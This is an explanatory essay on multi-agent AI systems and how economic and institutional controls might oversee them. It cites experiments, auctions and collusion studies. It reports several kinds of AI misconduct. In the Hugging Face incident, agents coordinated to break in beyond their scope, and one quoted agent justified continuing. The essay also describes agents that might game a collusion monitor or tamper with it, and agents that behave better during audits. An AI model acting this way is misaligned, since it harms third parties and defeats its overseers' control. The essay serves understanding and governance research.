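In one run of the news task, one of the organisation's agents wrote documentation saying that the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that prioritised it. Neither saw the other's work. The code ranked articles by 0.7 times their misinformation score plus 0.3 times the program's confidence, highest first. Of the 50 articles it chose, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent. Both missed the instructions' target of less than 5%.

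This looks at least as much like a bug as a bad decision, but readers of the news site would get the same articles either way. It is also an extreme case, since the average ethics gap in the news task was only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The approval system was supposed to catch such errors, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

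### A newer model and other developers' models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had specifically evaluated safety in agentic work. The table gives the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, with all scores between 0 and 1:

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
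| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The ethics gap almost closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both the single agent and the organisation by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. In the tasks about a car factory and an election, a few of the Opus 4.5 organisations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores, which the averages don't show.

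The two OpenAI models tested showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation. GPT-5 mini's agents often failed to send or format their emails correctly, so the single agent was frequently better at business too. Since OpenAI doesn't train its models on Claude's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published specification, and again found a difference in only some tasks, such as 1.4 points in the lending task. Putting AI agents into an organisation therefore doesn't always make them behave worse. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better or worse.

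The tasks also limit what can be inferred from the experiment, because Shen and colleagues designed them so that the most profitable answer would be unethical. Any system that tries harder to please the client is therefore likely to score lower on ethics, and the finding may partly reflect that organisations pursued their assignment more fully. Many jobs, such as translating a washing machine manual, involve no conflict between profit and ethics, and the experiment can't show how common that conflict is in real work.

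But Shen and colleagues claim only that a model can follow its developer's specification when it works alone and fail to do so in an organisation. A few realistic examples are enough to establish that. A developer who tested only the single agent on the lending task would have had no warning of what the consultancy would propose.

Across 90 sampled versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents, the gap did not depend strongly on structure. Some versions were strictly hierarchical and others had no hierarchy. The agents' instructions mattered more, and proposals were less ethical when a larger share of the agents had been told to ignore ethics.

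### Group discussion among AI agents

Other experiments suggest that discussion itself can change what models accept. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave language models dilemmas in which harming one person directly would help a larger number. Every model found the harm more acceptable in a group than alone. Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. People in groups become more sensitive to the consequences, whereas the models became either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between the people affected. A remedy that works on a human committee might therefore fail on a committee of models, even though both reach the same verdicts. (Whether the shift is a fault at all depends on one's moral theory, since a utilitarian would welcome it.)

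Groups of models also waste expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that AI teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of what their best member should have made possible, even when they knew which member that was. The teams tried to compromise between the expert's answer and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. In Condorcet's terms, they gave the expert too little weight. Compromising also made the teams harder for a hostile participant to mislead. A group may therefore be safer than a single model that trusts the wrong person, but give worse answers when everyone is honest.

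According to *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), discussion in AI groups more often improves on the average member's answer than preserves the best member's, as it does in human groups. But AI groups conform more strongly than human groups, agree sooner, and make less use of facts that only one member knows. This last difference is a serious weakness. Hayek thought the great strength of markets was their use of such facts.

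### When a team beats a single agent

AI teams can do much better than a single agent if the work suits them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Each team had the same computing budget as the single agent, so it couldn't do better simply by using more computation.

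In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. If the agent alone had solved 40 problems out of 100, the team would have solved about 72. This work divides well because one agent can study costs while another studies sales. But on a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

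Amdahl's law predicts that extra workers won't speed up work that must happen in sequence, but it doesn't predict that they will do harm. Kim and colleagues attribute the harm to coordination. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one continuous record, while agents in a team have to compress what they have learned into messages. The messages lose detail, and writing and reading them uses up part of a fixed budget.

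Team structure affected how mistakes spread. By the study's measure, teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking the results, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. Checking helped much less in Shen's software team, perhaps because its reviewers checked only whether the code passed its tests, which didn't cover the ethical problem.

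Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Once it succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in performance. The model was better at ranking the structures, and correctly predicted the best one in 87% of the cases held back to test it.

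### Language models in Vernon Smith's auction

Agents can also be organised through a market instead of a manager. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put language models into the kind of auction that Vernon Smith tested with people in experiments published in 1962. Eleven buyers valued the good at between $0.75 and $3.25, and eleven sellers had costs in the same range. Supply matches demand at $2.00, with six trades. In the sixth, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both $2.00, so the trade adds no gain, and five trades are enough to reach the maximum total gain of $7.50.

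| Traders | Share of the possible gain, round 1 | Share of the possible gain, round 5 | Spread of prices around $2.00, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 28.1% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | Not given | Not given | 3.5% |

In Gode and Sunder's markets, programs that bid at random but never traded at a loss obtained close to 99% of the possible gain. Far more sophisticated traders did worse, although under different conditions.

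The reason seems to be that the language models bargained too slowly. They usually improved on the best bid or offer by a single cent. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best offer is $2.50, closing the gap this way takes about 100 turns. A round allowed at most 300 turns for the whole market. GPT-5.4's agents mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared, and they completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round on average. Each agent was trying to get a good price, as instructed, but together they missed profitable trades.

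This may mean that the models are slow rather than unable to trade efficiently. Their instructions mentioned a limit on the number of orders but didn't say what it was, so they couldn't know how long they could hold out. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might lead to more trades. They also caution against concluding that bigger models make worse traders, since they tested only three models and didn't design the experiment to study size.

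The result shows that traders' behaviour matters even when the market rules are good. Smith's rules work well with people and even with random bidders, but a designer can't assume they will work equally well with a new kind of trader. The result also affects how regulators should look for price-fixing. Prices that stay above the competitive level can be a sign of collusion, but the GPT-5.4 mini agents kept the average price above $2.00 in every round without any evidence of a secret agreement.

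### Agents that organised themselves

In all these experiments, researchers decided which agents would work together. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents worked together although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated over several days to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of some 1,200 agents that made contact with one another, about 700 took part in the attack. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had badly underestimated the scale beforehand, assuming that a few agents had broken out separately or that one agent had started several others.

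The incident shows that AI agents can form a large group without anyone designing it, and that the group can do serious harm. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the agents behaved worse together than they would have alone. We also can't tell from the numbers why the other 500 stayed out. They may have objected or been busy with something else.

### Could general intelligence arise from a network?

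Much safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear as a single model from a single developer. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it might instead appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this a hypothesis about the future and don't claim that today's agents form such a network.

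A team of AI agents could produce a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts figures from them, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. Agents could achieve something similar without a coordinator by buying services from one another, as firms do. Some philosophers think corporations are group agents with aims of their own, and a network of AI agents could become one too.

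These agents can't write the report alone because each has only one tool. A single agent with all three might manage well, so the example proves less than it seems to, and the argument depends more on cost. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the most capable models are too expensive for most jobs, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They expect this to produce many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to the right one. Common standards for communication between agents would make them easier to combine.

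That is a good reason to expect large networks of agents, but a weaker reason to expect general intelligence from them. A thousand agents that each process a different kind of invoice still could not plan a school timetable. Long chains of agents are also fragile. Suppose 20 agents work in sequence, each does its part correctly 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. The job then succeeds only 36% of the time. If a coordinator corrects three-quarters of the mistakes, the success rate rises to 78%.

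Progress in single models makes it less likely that a patchwork of weaker models will become generally capable first. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not yet complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but METR, using its usual method, later estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. And if Kim and colleagues are right that teams add less as their members improve, a single model might become generally capable before any patchwork does. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) also concludes that researchers have not yet convincingly established when groups of models become more than the sum of their members.

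Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups of AI systems could become superintelligent, but this is not independent support for the patchwork idea, because Matija Franklin worked on both papers. The suggestion is also a conjecture, and they list unsolved problems that such a group would face, including how to stop one persuasive agent from misleading the rest.

A patchwork would be hard to recognise if it arose. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network may have no single developer or release date. It might improve gradually as agents joined, or suddenly when somebody introduced better software for dividing up tasks. People might also be part of it, doing small jobs for agents that set the overall goals. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot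 of information. Anyone doing this would need access to the messages and results of agents that belong to many companies.

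## What has kept institutions serving people, and would it hold for AI?

An employer can't watch everything a large staff does, and the same is true of anyone overseeing a large network of AI agents. Economists call the employer a principal and the employee an agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent may not do what the principal wants, because their interests and information differ.

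*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists three information gaps behind the problem. A homeowner who hires a roofer may face all three. Before she hires him, she can't tell how good he is (adverse selection). While he works, she can't see whether he seals every joint (moral hazard). If the roof leaks and she is sure he skimped, she may still be unable to prove it in court (non-verifiability).

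A complete contract would fix the roofer's pay for everything he could do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that people can hardly ever write one, because they can't foresee every situation and writing down even the ones they foresee costs too much. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide once everyone knows more.

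### A bonus for test scores

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how paying for results, which seems to avoid the need for a detailed contract, can backfire when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose a teacher divides her preparation time between test practice and creative problem-solving. The first hour she spends on each is worth 10 points to her pupils, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The school can measure only test skills.

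| Pay | Hours on tests | Hours on problem-solving | Gain in test skills | Gain in problem-solving | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 4 | 4 | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| Small bonus for scores | 5 | 4 | 40 | 34 | 74 |
| Large bonus for scores | 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

She works two more hours under the large bonus than under the fixed salary, yet her pupils gain less. The school sees only that test skills have risen from 34 to 55, so it thinks the bonus is a success. Goodhart's law predicts this. Holmström and Milgrom's result adds a remedy, which is to reward the measurable part of a job less strongly than one could. In this example a small bonus works best, but if even a small one drew her away from problem-solving, the school should pay a fixed salary.

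### Rewards as contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, has the same defect as a contract. Designers can't foresee every situation, so errors in the formula are common and largely unavoidable. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to go in circles hitting targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

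The lesson about bonuses also applies to AI. Fetching coffee involves two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anybody on the way, though a designer may think of it as one. A self-driving car's designers can easily reward speed but have trouble measuring how considerately the car treats other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designers may need to weaken the reward for speed to keep the car from sacrificing consideration for it.

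Another economic remedy is to sell the business to the agent. If profit depends mostly on managerial decisions that can't be measured, a manager will make them more carefully once she owns the firm and bears the results. For a program that tags photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that also depends on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. Such a reward would probably have penalised Google's software for labelling Black people as gorillas.

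But it would give the program only the company's interests. Korinek and Balwit call this "direct alignment" in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) and contrast it with "social alignment", which takes account of everyone the program affects. A program that keeps people on a website by making politics more bitter may serve its operator perfectly.

Law and custom also fill gaps in contracts between people, but they don't do this for reward functions. Suppose a woman is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult law and custom as she does. They don't think designers could install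 a fixed list of norms instead, because the right behavior depends on the situation. For example, nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients.

In 2018 this was a distant goal, but a current language model can easily work out that it should spare the vase. It may still lack the woman's reasons for acting on that knowledge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent understood the unwritten term, since it noted that the break-in was "outside intended scope", but it argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

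### How far does the economics transfer?

Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and ask how to pay him. Korinek and Balwit point out that AI developers face the more basic question of which goals to give the agent. Developers don't have to pay an AI to overcome laziness, but they can't yet install goals reliably. Once training has produced a goal they didn't intend, they face the economists' problem of influencing an agent whose goals are already set.

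Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has warned that people could lose control to AI systems that seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit what economists know about agents who fail the people they work for. Economists measure such failures by "agency rents", the extra that agents gain because nobody can fully check on them. If a plumber does three days' work and bills for five, he earns a rent of two days' pay, and his customer loses that money but keeps control of her house.

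Carlier and Davidson examined this dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that the economic findings don't transfer easily in either direction. The models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and their results depend heavily on details. Rents are also too narrow a measure, because they cover only the dealings between one principal and one agent, which are just part of what people fear from AI. Carlier and Davidson still thought economists could extend the models to estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might gather.

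*And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, a reply to Hanson, argues that human agents also betray their principals as much as they can get away with. A plumber who overbills charges for two extra days rather than twenty because his customer would notice twenty and could sue him or hire someone else. Hanson's evidence therefore comes from a world where courts and competition usually restrain agents, and it can't show what would happen if they didn't.

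The same question comes up when one AI agent hands work to another and so becomes a principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have concepts for "scheming", in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals. A supervisor can use a concept such as moral hazard to identify what it needs to see, but somebody still has to make that information visible.

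### What the usual controls rely on

An audit relies on records that the people being audited can't alter and on an auditor who is independent of those people. AI can supply better records than any bank, because a developer can store every message an agent sends and put the agent in the same situation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a clerk. But an agent that recognises an audit may behave better during it, just as Volkswagen's cars polluted less during emissions tests. The developer also usually controls the records. Illinois has applied auditing to AI through a 2026 law.

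Whistle-blowing relies on insiders who see wrongdoing and can safely tell somebody outside. A company that replaces its staff with AI has fewer such people. AI agents could report wrongdoing too, but only if someone gives them a channel and listens. In Shen et al.'s consultancy, colleagues ignored agents that objected. But an agent with a channel could also misread a file and accuse an innocent person.

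Staff can stop a plan by refusing to take part, but this check depends on the plan needing many people who decide separately. A plan that needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of stopping it, almost never goes ahead. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, they may all make the same decision. In that case, a model with a 1% chance of refusing lets the plan through 99% of the time. Uniformity could also help. If the developer trains the model to refuse 99% of the time, a manager can't switch to a more compliant copy. But he can reword his request, and if each attempt is independent, there is a 63% chance that the model will agree at least once in 100 attempts.

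Liability relies on a court being able to identify a culprit who has something to lose. An AI agent normally owns nothing and can't go to prison, so the penalty has to fall on its developer or user. This works well if they could have prevented the harm, but less well if neither could have foreseen what the agent did.

Competition relies on customers who can recognise bad service and go elsewhere. Customers have plenty of AI products to choose from, but they may not notice that an assistant's advice is slightly slanted. If many of these products run on the same few models, switching may not help either.

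Elections let people remove those in power, but only if officials and soldiers respect the result. People affected by an AI model have no comparable vote. Its developer decides whether to withdraw it, and can do so far more easily than voters can remove a government, at least while the model can't resist.

### Machines on probation

Danzig proposes supervising AI systems the way governments supervise junior officials. Engineers usually test a machine thoroughly and then accept it for use. A junior official also passes tests, but then serves a supervised probation. After that, audits continue, and superiors either widen his responsibilities or remove him. Danzig thinks this approach suits machines that keep changing and that people use in situations nobody can fully predict.

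A probation period can be too short for the responsibilities that follow it. Suppose a benefits office checks 300 of an AI agent's decisions and finds no serious errors. If the agent made such errors in 1% of cases, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none, so the office can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But even a rate just below 1% would mean nearly 10,000 serious errors a year for an agent that decides a million cases, compared with fewer than ten for an official who decides 1,000. The office should therefore extend the agent's responsibilities in stages and check more cases at each stage. The agent may decide 300 cases in an hour, so the stages can be short if people have time to check its decisions.

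A promotion also loses some of its meaning when the developer replaces the model, because the record behind it belongs to the new model's predecessor. Danzig himself worries that there is too little time, since armed forces took centuries to develop ways to manage soldiers. He also complains that governments and companies spend far more on developing AI than on training the lawyers, auditors and inspectors who will have to regulate it.

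### Fines for machines that collude

Other researchers want to control groups of AI agents through rules and penalties, as a state controls companies. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour, because models may acquire unintended goals and agents that behave well alone may collude in a group. They propose changing the agents' incentives rather than the agents themselves. Public rules would define what each agent may do, what a monitor watches for and the penalties for violations.

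In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a simulated market with two firms and two goods. A language model ran each firm, choosing how much of each good to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market so that each made mostly one good.

Figures from the study they set out to replicate show how much two firms can gain by dividing the markets for two goods between them. Suppose the price of each good is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with a different cheaper good for each firm. If each firm chooses its best output given what the other makes, both goods sell for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good and sets output like a monopolist, the price is 70 and each earns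 1,800, a gain of about 356. The buyers of each good lose about 444.

To deter this, the expected penalty must at least match the gain, or *pS* ≥ 356, where *p* is the chance of punishment and *S* is the penalty. If the monitor catches collusion half the time, the penalty has to be at least 711.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements, running each 90 times. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a simple program monitored the public data and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could also earn credits by returning to competition.

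| Arrangement | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban had almost no effect overall, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average score was higher with the ban. Monitoring and fines lowered the score in all six combinations of models. If monitoring and fines made no difference, all six scores would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

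This is decent evidence that penalties can work where instructions fail, but the score overstates the method's success. The researchers calculated it from how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated the market for each good, and the monitor checked for the same signs. Firms could therefore have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping prices high. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, though the fines account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market of two firms is very simple.

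The fines also had two advantages that real regulators may lack. The agents were instructed to make a profit, so losing money mattered to them, and they could not tamper with the monitor. Fines would not help much against agents that wanted something other than profit and could break into the monitoring program, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A company run by AI

Nobody can fine an AI agent without knowing which agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest admits to approving the plan.

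Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs to trace each AI agent's action to a responsible person, which they call "thin" identity. It also needs to tell agents apart by their goals, which they call "thick" identity, because punishing one agent won't deter another with different goals.

One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and be taken to court. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, which investigators could trace to the owners. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents.

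Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose the wrong agents would waste their resources and fail. The survivors would have coherent goals and would obey the law when they would lose more than they gained by breaking it, even if none of their managers cared about the law.

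Selection may work better among A-corps than among ordinary firms, because a successful A-corp could copy its managers exactly. But selection favours A-corps that keep their resources, including those that are good at hiding what they do. Coherence also makes an agent better at pursuing a bad goal.

Fines also have a limit, because an A-corp can't pay more than it owns. Suppose it owns $10,000 and can earn $5,000 from a shortcut that has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the A-corp can lose little more than its $10,000, so its own expected loss is only about $1,000 and it takes the shortcut. Lawmakers could require it to carry insurance, as they do for drivers. The insurer would then have a reason to watch for risky behaviour and would charge more for it.

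### If institutions stop needing people

All these controls assume that people stay strong enough to use them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this strength without any AI system rebelling. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
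3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, as when companies use their wealth to change laws in their favour.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

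The argument may supply the premise that Grace found missing from the case for AI catastrophe, since corporations have always needed people. It also explains how the result could come about without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Young people have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect AI to take over, and as fewer of them learn it, employers depend more on AI.

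Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most of the money people spend comes from their work, and their spending influences what the economy produces. If an economy of 100 with wages of 60 grows to 1,000 while the share of wages drops to 6%, total wages are still 60. Workers can buy as much as before, provided prices don't change, but their spending directs a much smaller share of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if, for example, AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food.

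States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive government. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines for police and soldiers, would have less reason to respond to its citizens.

History supports this only in part. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, but this dependence won those people no rights. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need, by striking, leaving or refusing to fight. AI would reduce even free workers' power, because a strike costs an employer little if machines can do the work.

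Oil-rich countries give a rough idea of what happens when a state needs less from its taxpayers. Saudi Arabia has long lived mainly on oil and has never elected a national parliament. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. This suggests that institutions can survive the loss of one of their supports if they are already strong. But Norway still needed its people's work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if AI replaced that work, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

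### Would ownership, law or honest advisers be enough?

One objection is that people would own the AI companies, so they could have influence and income without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or public payments could keep people comfortable. But many people own hardly any shares, and property is worth something only while a state protects it. If the state no longer needs its citizens, their shares depend on its goodwill, as do their votes.

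Voters could also use the law to tax AI companies, share out the money and reserve certain decisions for people. This is the best remedy while elections still work, since a majority can pass such laws without owning anything. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies will use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Countries may also hesitate to tax or restrict AI if they fear falling behind their rivals. These are reasons to act early, but they don't show that action must fail. Governments banned leaded petrol even though refiners and carmakers had money and influence too.

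Another objection is that everyone could have an AI adviser that really served them. It could explain a complicated law, warn of a manipulative advertisement and notice that its owner was losing influence. Großmann replies that well-aligned systems can still form a harmful society. An honest adviser in 1930 might have told each driver to buy leaded petrol, because it stopped the engine from knocking and one car made hardly any difference to the air. An honest adviser today might similarly tell each employer to replace staff with AI before a competitor does.

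But good advisers could also help people out of such traps. The drivers needed a law that bound them all, and advisers could have helped them see this, draft the law and find allies. Even with honest advisers, though, people would still need the votes or bargaining power to get such a law passed.

The whole argument also assumes that progress in AI will be uninterrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share this assumption. If progress stopped while some essential work still needed people, those people could demand a great deal, as dockers can when a country's trade passes through a few ports. This would protect everyone else only if the essential workers used their power on others' behalf.
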